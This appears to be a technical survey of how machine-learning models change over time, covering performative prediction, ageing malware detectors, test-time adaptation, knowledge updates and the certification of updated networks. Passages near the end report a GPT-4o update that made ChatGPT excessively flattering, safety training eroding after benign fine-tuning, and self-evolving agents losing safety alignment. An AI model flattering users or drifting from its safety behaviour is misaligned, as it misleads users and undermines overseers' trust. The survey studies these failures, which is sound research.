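Moving the weights by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the loss curves upwards by at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that only one stable point exists. With the squared error ½(z − θ)² in the house-price example, β and γ are both 1, so the ratio is ε.

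They also show that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases. This makes the theorem hard to apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also stresses that repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge if one of the assumptions is missing.

### Stable, optimal and accurate

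Developers can get a stable model by retraining, but it may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that we can read as loan repayment. Applicants fall into two equally large groups, and the model predicts repayment with probability ½ + θ for one and ½ − θ for the other. The actual probabilities are ½ + 0.2 + 0.25θ and ½ − 0.2 − 0.25θ (the numbers are again invented). They depend on θ because people with better scores get better terms.

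The stable model (θ = 0.27) predicts that 77% of the favoured group will repay, and 77% do. The optimal model (θ = 0.4) predicts 90%, but only 80% repay. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.170 compared with 0.179, because its exaggerated scores push outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. In the other group, repayment falls from 23% under the stable model to 20% under the optimal one. A bank can therefore lower its performative risk by making its weaker customers default more often, so a low risk does not by itself show that a system works well for the people it scores.

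The stable model can also be the worst possible choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves this for a case where ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so retraining converges. For example, suppose the loss is ½θ² − zθ and the model causes the outcome z = 0.75θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. The loss equals ½(θ − z)² − ½z², so large outcomes lower it through the second term, and retraining shrinks those outcomes toward zero. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models have similar weights when ε is small compared with γ, but the weights may not be similar enough for every purpose.

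Some responses are abrupt. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. A tiny change in the model can therefore change a student's prospects considerably, so no finite ε describes the response. In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No single forecast is then stable, and retraining on the latest outcome produces the forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, each as wrong as possible.

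Farina and Perdomo avoid this with a mixture, which picks at random among the models trained so far. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture brings about. They prove that, no matter how people respond to the predictions, the mixture becomes stable if the learning algorithm has low regret against the best single model in hindsight. One such algorithm retrains on the entire history instead of the latest data. In the extreme case, its forecasts approach ½ and the squared error falls from 1 to ¼. The result also applies to several developers whose models influence the same data, such as the makers of competing navigation apps.

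There is also a computational reason to use mixtures. Farina and Perdomo cite a recent proof that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is above 1, even if the other conditions hold. There is no known efficient algorithm for PPAD-hard problems, which include finding equilibria in games.

They suggest that their theorem explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. This is true only in a limited sense, because the regret bounds they use assume that the weights stay within fixed limits. Suppose the house-price company never forecasts a fall or a rise above 10%. With ε = 1.2, its forecasts climb to 10% and stay there, while prices rise by 13%. No permitted forecast is closer to 13%, so the model is stable, but it is wrong by three percentage points every month. A robustness criterion for a system with feedback should limit the performative risk, because stability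 shows only that more retraining would not improve the model.

### Slow reactions and outside drift

A distribution map assumes that people react immediately and completely. But a loan applicant may need months to build a credit history that suits a new model, as *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) points out. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) therefore makes the next distribution depend on both the previous one and the current model, as the function G does in the unrolled feedback loop.

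Such memory can make a dangerous loop look harmless. Suppose house prices complete only a tenth of their reaction each month. With ε = 0.5, retraining gives θ_next = 0.95θ + 0.1, which still converges to 2. With ε = 1.2, it gives θ_next = 1.02θ + 0.1, which still diverges. Starting from zero, the forecasts after a year are 0.92 and 1.34. A year of data would hardly distinguish the converging loop from the diverging one, especially if the measurements were noisy.

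More recent work allows more complicated reactions. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers a broad class of non-linear dynamics and does not require a convex objective, but it proves only that the method reaches a point where the objective's slope is zero, which need not be a good solution. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the mix of user groups changes with the accuracy each group receives. For instance, if people whom a speech recogniser misunderstands stop using it, they disappear from its data. Its measured accuracy may then rise, and its developers have even less reason to make the next version work for them.

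Outside drift and feedback usually occur together. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) already lets the data depend on both time and the current decision, and aims to track the moving stable point. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separate the two influences. At time t, the data distribution is

(1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where a share αₜ of the data ignores the model and follows an outside distribution Pₜ. Retraining now converges towards the current stable point if (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ is below 1. This is a weaker condition than before, because people who don't react to the model hold the system in place.

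Suppose that half of the house buyers never see the forecast, and that prices for them rise by p. With μ = 1 and ε = 1.2 for the other half, retraining gives

θ_next = 0.5 + 0.6θ + 0.5p.

Feedback can amplify outside drift even when it is too weak to make the system unstable. If p stays at 1, the forecasts settle at 2.5, whereas they would grow without limit if everyone reacted. If p rises by one point, the stable forecast rises by 1.25. Without feedback it would rise by only 0.5, because the change affects half of the market.

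Lee and Zrnic bound the regret of retraining relative to the moving stable points. Apart from constants, the bound is the initial distance plus the total distance the stable points travel (the path length). To bound regret relative to the optimal models, they need a different method, which releases two slightly different models to two halves of the population and compares the results. This second bound is larger and requires the performative risk to be convex.

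A simulation based on credit data from 30,000 people tested the stability results. When the outside population changed at random in every round, regret was lower if that population's share of the data shrank quickly. When the outside population stayed the same, regret was lowest if it made up all of the data. Both results agree with the theory, but the researchers programmed the simulated applicants to react as the theory assumes, so the simulation checks the mathematics and provides little evidence about how real applicants behave.

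### Strategic users and attackers

The simulated applicants were strategic, meaning that they changed their features to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues use the same kind of response. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a lower predicted risk of default against the cost of changing, say, the number of open credit lines. If the benefit is proportional to the score and the cost grows with the square of the change, the best response is

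x′ = x − εθ

for the features that the applicant can change. The cheaper a change is, the larger ε becomes. The applicant's actual risk stays the same, so people with given features are now riskier than people with those features used to be. In the terms used for distribution shift, this is concept shift, and the model caused it.

In the simulation, all applicants shift their features by the same amount, so all scores fall equally and the bank could restore its old decisions by moving the threshold. Real applicants differ in how easily they can change their features, so those with good advisers can get better scores than safer applicants. Retraining that works in the simulation may therefore work less well at a real bank.

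Unlike strategic applicants, who want a good result for themselves, attackers may want the model to fail. Such an attacker could always choose the answer that the model considers less likely, setting the outcome to 1 when the forecast is below ½ and to 0 otherwise. Retraining on the entire history achieves low regret against this attacker, because no fixed forecast would have done better in hindsight. But the model's forecasts approach ½, so a model can have low regret against an opponent who adapts and still be no more useful than a coin toss.

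The convergence theorem for retraining is unlikely to help either, because it assumes that a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. An attacker who switches to whichever attack currently works can respond to a small update with completely different inputs.

Tests with adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defences that had performed well against a fixed set of attacks. A fixed set was collected before the attackers could study the defence, so it represents the data that some earlier model attracted. For a criterion to cover adaptive attackers, its domain has to depend on the model:

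R(θ, Q) ≤ τ for every Q in 𝒬(θ),

where 𝒬(θ) contains the distributions that an attacker with stated knowledge and resources could produce against the model with weights θ. An update changes θ and with it this set. The testers then have to search for new attacks against the new version, because replaying the old ones checks it only against attacks designed for its predecessor.

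## What has been observed in models that age or are updated?

Malware authors study detectors and change their programs to evade them. Researchers have malware samples with known dates going back more than ten years, so malware detection is a good place to observe how a model ages.

### Malware detectors tested in time order

In 2018, published detectors of malicious Android apps had F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 is high only if precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags) are both high. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that such scores were inflated, partly because researchers had ignored the apps' dates when splitting them into training and test data.

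The extended study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also called *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 259,230 apps, about 10% of them malicious. The researchers trained Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same inputs, on apps from 2014 and tested them, unchanged, on apps from the next 48 months. Drebin's monthly F1 averaged 0.50 in this test, compared with an F1 of 0.85 when the researchers mixed apps from all five years at random. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of each family into the training data, whereas a detector in use has to classify apps from new families without having trained on any of their members.

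The average over the 48 months, which is a version of the average rule, hides large changes in performance over time. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.14 in the last three, although it rose from 0.31 in months 25 to 27 to 0.55 in months 43 to 45. With a tolerance of 0.15, Drebin would satisfy the anchored rule for one year and violate it in every quarter after that.

The length of the test also affected which detector looked more robust. Over the first 24 months, DeepDrebin averaged 0.64 and Drebin 0.61, consistent with the 2018 study's finding that deep learning aged better. Over all 48 months, DeepDrebin averaged 0.49 and Drebin 0.50.

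The share of malware in the test data also has a large effect on the F1 score. A version of Drebin trained mostly on malware had an F1 of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were. Recall stays about the same, but precision rises because there are fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake. This change in the share of malware is a label shift, and it can make an ageing detector appear to improve.

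In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the record to 2025 with 858,859 apps. They trained six kinds of detector on apps from 2013, then froze the detectors. They also tested two methods that adapt the detector every month, using correct labels for up to 400 apps. The table gives percentage results for detectors that examine an app's code and permissions without running it.

| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
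|---|---|---|---|
| Six frozen detectors, F1 | 89–92 | 39–44 | 28–36 |
| The same six, AUC | 97–98 | 68–85 | 80–85 |
| Monthly active learning, F1 | 96 | 87 | 71 |
| CADE, F1 | 92 | 52 | 21 |

Active learning, which selects apps for people to label, did far better than any of the six frozen detectors. CADE had the same labelling budget but ended below all six. The comparison is rough because the adaptive methods use different classifiers, but it shows that updating a model regularly does not guarantee better performance than leaving it unchanged.

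The frozen detectors' AUC held up much better than their F1. As in the London mammography deployment, the models still ranked cases fairly well after a fixed threshold stopped working. Resetting the threshold might therefore recover part of the loss, although F1 also depends on the share of malware in each period.

All these figures depend on how the researchers defined malware. Both teams counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They discarded the apps in between, which are probably the hardest to classify.

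### Ageing without an attacker

Models also age when nobody is attacking them. In 2008 a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches worked very well, but by 2013 it was predicting twice the actual number. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) mention this example in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of six tasks with dated examples. In their main test, they train a model on data from an earlier period, freeze it, and compare its results on unseen examples from that period with its results on later ones.

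| Task | Same period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news article from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The figures are accuracy in per cent except where marked. The table's average loss is 11.5 points, although the study's abstract gives an average drop of 20%. Neither average measures how common ageing is, because the researchers selected only tasks on which performance fell substantially.

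Only the environment changes in this test. The yearbook model's accuracy averaged 79.5% after 1970, a loss of about 18 points under the average rule. In its worst period, accuracy was 63.1%, a loss of about 35 points under the anchored rule. Accuracy did not always fall over time, since the model did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods and found none consistently better than ordinary training. One was a version of invariant risk minimisation that treats overlapping stretches of time as separate environments. It beat ordinary training on two tasks and did worse on four, including the satellite images (45.0% compared with 54.1%). One possible explanation is that neighbouring stretches are too similar to reveal which features are unstable, but the experiment did not test this.

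Another method trained the model on one period after another, so that the most recent data had the most influence. This raised accuracy on later data from 45.9% to 50.3% for paper titles but lowered it from 54.1% to 44.3% for satellite images. These models had stopped learning when the main test began, so the result is about how to train a model before freezing it. A second test, in which the developers update the model and check each version on the next few periods, mostly led to the same conclusions.

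Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how common ageing is. They paired each of four standard types of model with each of 32 data sets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it after a randomly chosen delay. They measured the ratio of the later error to the initial error, which is the anchored rule with a ratio instead of a difference.

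They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs, but this figure is hard to interpret because they give no threshold for what counts as degradation. In a separate analysis, they treat a model as accurate while its mean squared error is less than double the initial value. This limit allows a larger drop in explained variance for models that explain less of it at first. If the variance stays constant, doubling the error takes a model from explaining 90% of the variance to 80%, or from 70% to 40%.

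The patterns of change are more informative than the percentage. Some models' errors barely changed for years. Other models' errors rose slowly, or were stable for a year and then rose abruptly. In some cases, the typical error stayed low while the spread between good and bad runs increased. On one data set, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model remained accurate.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift alone cannot explain. They are right that drift affects models differently, but a fixed model's risk depends only on its weights and the data distribution, so it cannot change if both stay the same. They excluded data sets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, which does not rule out gradual changes or changes in the inputs. Their evidence fits a simpler explanation, in which the same small drift harms some models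 much more than others.

Seasons are one source of such drift. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year. If old conditions return, a developer who keeps only recent data discards examples that will soon be relevant again.

### Language models and later events

A language model's knowledge of the world mostly ends at the cutoff date of its training data. *TiEBe* (2025) tested several models on notable events and found that accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but clearly lower for those from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more often to answer questions about the later period. Refusals lower a model's accuracy, but a model that declines to answer questions about events it has never read about may still satisfy a specification against false statements.

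The drop is regular enough that *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses it to estimate when a model's training data end. It tests the model on 1,713 questions about dated events that nobody could have answered reliably in advance, then searches for the dates at which accuracy changes.

These studies ask about different events in each period, rather than giving two versions the same questions, so later questions may be harder. *NeoQA* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its experiment with weekly news quizzes, but attributes most of the decline to outdated knowledge because accuracy fell for every model tested.

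The measured gap also depends on how the questions are worded. *Test of Time* (2025) used another language model to rephrase multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia while keeping the answers. GPT-4 had scored 1.04 points lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier ones, but with the new wording it scored 2.81 points higher on the later events. For GPT-4o mini, the gap shrank from 7.59 points to 4.99. A gap of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of ageing, though rewording did not remove GPT-4o mini's larger gap.

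Language models with a narrower job can be tested on the same task throughout. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes models trained on radiology reports from 2017 and tested in 90-day windows from 2018 to 2022. For a model with about one billion weights, the better of two training methods raised average F1 from 0.615 to 0.750 and reduced the standard deviation between windows from 0.100 to 0.084. The study also reports that the standard deviation fell from 16% to 11% of the mean, but about half of that drop comes from the higher mean, so this measure exaggerates how much steadier the model became.

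### What an update to a model's knowledge costs

A developer can update a language model by continuing its training on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models of one to eight billion weights, using web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Both the model and the environment changed, and the researchers compared the old and new versions on the same questions, drawn from daily news.

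Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff when updated, while a small Llama model did slightly better without the update. Across all six, F1 averaged over the answer classes rose by 0.043 for these events and by 0.027 for events before the cutoff. The researchers conclude that updating did not cause catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier knowledge.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages. On true/false questions about the earlier period, one OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across the six models, the share that went from right to wrong ranged from 8.5% to 13.1%. Two models lost more correct answers than they gained. Larsen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two versions of Transpara, the mammography software. The newer version was better on average but made new errors on particular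 cases.

Some of these changes are probably luck. If a model doesn't know whether a statement is true, retraining can change its guess without destroying any knowledge. But Öncel and colleagues also compared 191 combinations of models and training settings and found that those with more gains tended to have more losses. Their fitted line is

losses = 0.60 × gains + 2.5 percentage points.

A version that gains 10 points thus loses about 8.5, for a net improvement of 1.5. For a gain of 20 points, the net improvement is 5.5. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

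The small amount of forgetting also depends on the data. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new collections had never appeared in an earlier one. The collectors had visited the other pages before, so the updates partly repeated old material. Researchers in continual learning add such repetition deliberately, but here it was already in the data. An update on entirely new text might cause more forgetting.

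The averages may also overstate the gains from updating, because the researchers tried several learning rates for each model and reported the best. And some of the gain has little to do with learning the news. Five of the six models improved even on events that happened after the new training data ended, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The models could not have read about those events, so they must have benefited from something else, such as better background knowledge.

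### Adaptation that collapses

Continued pretraining produces a new version that developers can test before release. Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, without labels, so nobody checks each version before the next input arrives. Tent, a common method, makes an image classifier's predictions more confident by adjusting part of the model to minimise entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A prediction of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" has an entropy of 0.67, while one of 99% "cat" and 1% "dog" has an entropy of 0.06. The second prediction scores better even if the image shows a dog.

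In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images with gradually changing artificial defects such as noise and blur. They count a method as having collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the original, frozen model on the same images. This criterion compares the current version with the first version on current data, as in the Baseline protocol of Feng and colleagues. Press and colleagues also mixed the defects so that the frozen model's accuracy stayed nearly constant. Comparing the adapted model's accuracy with its own starting accuracy would therefore give almost the same result.

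The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for a standard image classifier at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA refines Tent by skipping uncertain images and those that resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. RDumb is ETA except that it restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates.

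ETA's result depends on the length of the test. On an older benchmark a tenth as long, it reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, and showed no sign of collapse. Judged on that benchmark alone, it would have seemed one of the most robust methods. Weight growth gives no early warning either, because in the researchers' analysis the weights exploded only after accuracy had collapsed.

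The method in the second row of the table needs no long-term learning. It rescales the network's internal signals to match the average and spread of the current batch of images, then starts again with the next batch. Jensen and colleagues would call it responsive rather than adaptive, because it retains nothing. It beat the frozen model at every level of difficulty, and it accumulates no changes that could go wrong.

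EATA's penalty is similar to requiring the weights to stay within a region around the original version, but it only discourages large changes instead of forbidding them. It worked for the classifier in the table. On the medium stream with a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA reached 38.5%, below the frozen model's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty did not help. RDumb reached 50.2%.

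Resetting works because the useful part of the adaptation is quick. ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declines more slowly than it had improved. Besbes and colleagues analysed the same design, regular restarts, for drifting environments. However, restarting too often lowers accuracy. On a separate test set, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 44.4% with one every 250, and between 46.0% and 46.7% with intervals of 500 to 2,000 updates.

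A reset also discards what the model has just learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that a single interval is unlikely to suit every case. It proposes a method that performs about as well as RDumb and has no interval to tune. Whether the drops matter depends on the criterion. Immediately after a reset, RDumb is identical to the frozen model, so the reset itself cannot push it below that baseline. But the reset can violate the step rule, and the model takes about a fifth of each cycle to return to its best accuracy.

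Resetting doesn't always beat the frozen model, either. For one of nine network types on the hardest stream, RDumb averaged 8.0% and the frozen model 9.3%, which meets the researchers' own definition of collapse. All of these streams were artificial. In the 2026 study, performance also declined with other kinds of shift, such as drawings and paintings of familiar objects, and with newer methods designed to prevent the decline.

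### Robustness and safety training after an update

A model can keep its accuracy on old tasks and still lose its resistance to attack. Suppose every image has two features. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. A classifier that uses only the first feature is always right, and an attacker has to change that feature by more than 1 to alter its answer. If an update for a new task makes the classifier rely on the second feature instead, it still classifies every old image correctly, but a change slightly above 0.1 is now enough to alter its answer. A test for forgetting that measures only accuracy would not detect this loss of robustness.

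*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) reports such losses in real networks, where updates for new tasks easily erase the robustness gained from earlier defensive training. It proposes restricting the direction of each update to protect the network's behaviour on earlier data. The anchored rule for a system in continual learning therefore has to cover accuracy under attack as well as ordinary accuracy.

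Safety training can erode in a similar way. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chatbot on ordinary, harmless instructions can make it more willing to comply with dangerous requests. In one test, the share of such requests that Llama 2 answered harmfully rose from under 1% to about 16%. The environment had not changed, and nobody had chosen the data to weaken the safeguards. The percentages may not apply to current models, but the result shows why a model that meets a specification has to be tested against it again after an update, even one that seems unrelated.

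Öncel and colleagues recommend adding new knowledge before a model learns to follow instructions, and they found that the gains survive that later training. The final stage, which trains the model on people's preferences between answers, increased the benefit of the new knowledge in one model and slightly reduced it in another. A developer who follows this order has to repeat the later stages after every knowledge update, so a test of the updated base model does not cover the version that users receive.

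Agents can change without any update from their developer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that improve themselves through experience. They found that safety alignment could deteriorate as an agent accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused their own tools. These problems also affected agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models.

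The agent's memory and tools are part of its state, so the agent is a time-varying system even if the language model's weights stay fixed. The relevant criterion is anchored, meaning it checks whether the agent still satisfies the safety specification it satisfied when it started work. Testing the language model alone would miss the change, because an agent with an empty memory would pass the same test every day, even though the one in use, with months of notes, might fail.

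### When users cannot see the update

Users of a commercial chatbot often don't know when its developer has changed it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, which is a test of the step rule. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved considerably.

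Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured changes in behaviour, not ability. In the study's first version, every number in the test was prime, so a model could score almost perfectly by always answering "prime" and almost zero by always answering "composite". GPT-4 had apparently switched from the first answer to the second.

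The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised test that includes both kinds of number. If the two kinds are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so the June version did little better than that. But a fixed habit can't explain the March version's 84%, so the objection does not account for the whole decline. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. If so, the June version may still have had the ability, although the same prompt no longer brought it out.

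The criticism is stronger for the programming task. The study counted an answer as a success if the code ran exactly as GPT-4 had written it, and the share of such answers fell from 52% to 10%. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which are easy to remove but stop it from running. The drop is therefore almost no evidence about programming ability. But it matters to a company whose software passes the model's output directly to another program, because that software would have stopped working when the model was updated. The same update can satisfy a criterion about ability and violate one about the form of the output.

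Testing a model on only two dates also can't show whether its behaviour changed suddenly or gradually. *ChatLog* (2023) therefore records ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every month, and to some of them every day. These records can show when behaviour changed but not why, since only the developer knows what it altered.

Sometimes the developer misses the problem too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's account, the new version had done well in standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery.

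The update satisfied a step rule for the measures OpenAI tracked but failed a specification that nobody had turned into a test. Feedback probably contributed. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can score better while serving them worse, just as the bank in the loan example can lower its risk at its customers' expense. OpenAI returned to earlier weights, as RDumb does, but people had to notice the problem first.

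## Can a proof about one version be carried over to the next?

OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery because none of them tested for it. Any test of an updated model can miss problems the same way, because it covers only the cases that somebody tried. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every case in a stated set. But the proof applies to particular weights, so after an update the developer has a proof only about the old model.

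### What a certificate covers

For example, a classifier with two inputs and two weights might compute the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which the specification requires to be positive. With weights (2, 1) and input (1, 2), the score is 4. If each input may move by up to 0.5, the score is lowest at (0.5, 1.5), where it is 2.5. This calculation is a certificate that the score is positive for every permitted input.

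For a real network, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the problem as proving that

f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in D,

where D is a set of inputs and f is, for example, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true.

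Exact verification of a neural network can take a lot of computation. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which units are active, meaning that they receive a positive value, the network is linear and easy to verify. But 30 units whose state is unknown allow up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Guy Katz and co-authors showed in 2017 that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

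Interval bound propagation needs less computation than complete verification, but it can fail to prove properties that are true. It replaces each input with a range and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. The resulting bounds are sound but often too wide, because the calculation leaves out how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, for instance, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0. The strongest verifiers use tighter bounds, and when these are still inconclusive, they split the problem into cases and compute bounds for each one.

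Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks that researchers now try to verify. The competition included 3,618 problems on 553 networks, and 13 tools took part. The networks in one set, used for avoiding aircraft collisions, each have five inputs and about 13,000 weights. The team that proposed the two vision transformers deliberately kept them small, so they have two or three layers, about 70,000 weights and an accuracy of about 60%. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights.

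These are the sizes of the networks in the problems that were posed, and the networks in the problems that were solved may be smaller. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the 18 problems on VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change, and these may be easier than problems on a small network in which every input can vary. Even so, the largest network is far smaller than the language models with billions of weights that developers now update.

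A reported proof is also harder to check than a reported failure. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, but the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds an input that violates the property. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after searching a sample of inputs, and its developer calls these results unsound. A developer who relies on a certificate therefore needs to know which method produced it.

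### Reusing an earlier proof

After an update, the developer can verify the new version and reuse whatever part of the old proof still applies. In 2022, Shubham Ugare and co-authors developed proof transfer, which carries proofs from a network to approximations of it, such as a copy with rounded weights. Their 2023 method, incremental verification, lets complete verifiers reuse earlier work. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research and tests when one form of reuse saves time.

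After proving a property for one set of inputs, the verifier takes the ranges of the units at some layer k and widens them as far as it can while still proving that the remaining layers give the right answer. The method stores these widened ranges as a "template". For a new set of inputs, the verifier computes the ranges only up to layer k. If they fit inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

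A template is a statement about the layers after k, so it remains valid if an update changes only the layers before that point. If the update changes a later layer, the developer has to prove the template again. As Das and colleagues note, updates to neural networks typically modify weights across many layers, so a developer can't count on the later layers staying the same.

If a network has L layers and a share ρ of the questions fits a template placed after layer k, the verifier can avoid a share ρ(L − k)/L of the work. With seven layers and a template after the second, it avoids 43% of the work if 60% of the questions fit. But making templates and comparing ranges with them takes time, which can outweigh the saving.

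Das and colleagues compared verification methods in 48 configurations, using 750,000 questions per network about changes to a few pixels. An older method, which always puts templates at the same layers, ranged from 1.91 times as fast as ordinary verification to 14% slower. On one network for recognising handwritten digits, only 0.5% of the questions fitted the templates. Their own method first tests 200 questions per image to determine whether to use templates and where to put them. It was 1.13 times as fast as the older method on average.

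Templates fail when different questions leave different units undecided between active and inactive, because a template that covers all the questions has to leave all those units undecided and is then usually too vague to prove anything. The experiments tested many questions on one fixed network at a time, so they don't measure how well a proof holds after retraining. The same problem probably arises between versions if retraining changes which units are undecided.

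Proof reuse reduces the work of checking a new version without restricting what the model may learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the new version will pass.

### Certifying a region of weights

Another approach is to prove the property in advance for a whole region of weights, so that any update that stays inside the region needs no new proof. Hornischer's argument does not rule out this kind of guarantee.

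If each weight in the example can change by up to r, then at the input (1, 2) a change in the first weight can lower the score by up to r, and a change in the second by up to 2r. The score is therefore at least 4 − 3r, which is positive if r is less than 4/3.

Now let each input move by 0.5 as well. It is tempting to reuse the worst input from before, (0.5, 1.5), where the score is at least 2.5 − 2r. This suggests a limit of 5/4, which is too high. With r = 1.2, the weights could become (0.8, −0.2), and the input (0.5, 2.5) would then score 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Once the second weight can be negative, a larger second input lowers the score, so the worst input is a different one. The lowest score is now

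0.5(2 − r) + 2.5(1 − r) = 3.5 − 3r,

and the correct limit is 7/6. A developer who tested the new weights only on the old worst input would get a score of 0.1 and miss the failure.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

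E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T, with (x, y) from P.

Here φ is a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ is the highest acceptable average loss, and P is the distribution of the old task. The developer can train the model on any new data by any method and then project the result onto T, which means replacing it with the nearest point in T. If T is a box, with a separate interval for each weight, projection moves any weight outside its interval to the nearer end. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the new data. However, it doesn't cover performance on the new task, and a procedure that never changes the model also satisfies it.

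Finding the largest possible region is intractable, so the researchers look for a large box instead. They apply interval bound propagation to ranges of weights, which gives an upper limit on the error of every model in the box and takes up to four times as much computation as running the network normally. An optimiser then enlarges the box, with a penalty when this limit exceeds δ. The optimiser may overshoot, so they must certify the finished box with a final calculation.

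The calculation uses a sample of N cases, while the guarantee is about the whole distribution. For a cost between 0 and 1, the worst-case average on the sample therefore has to be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

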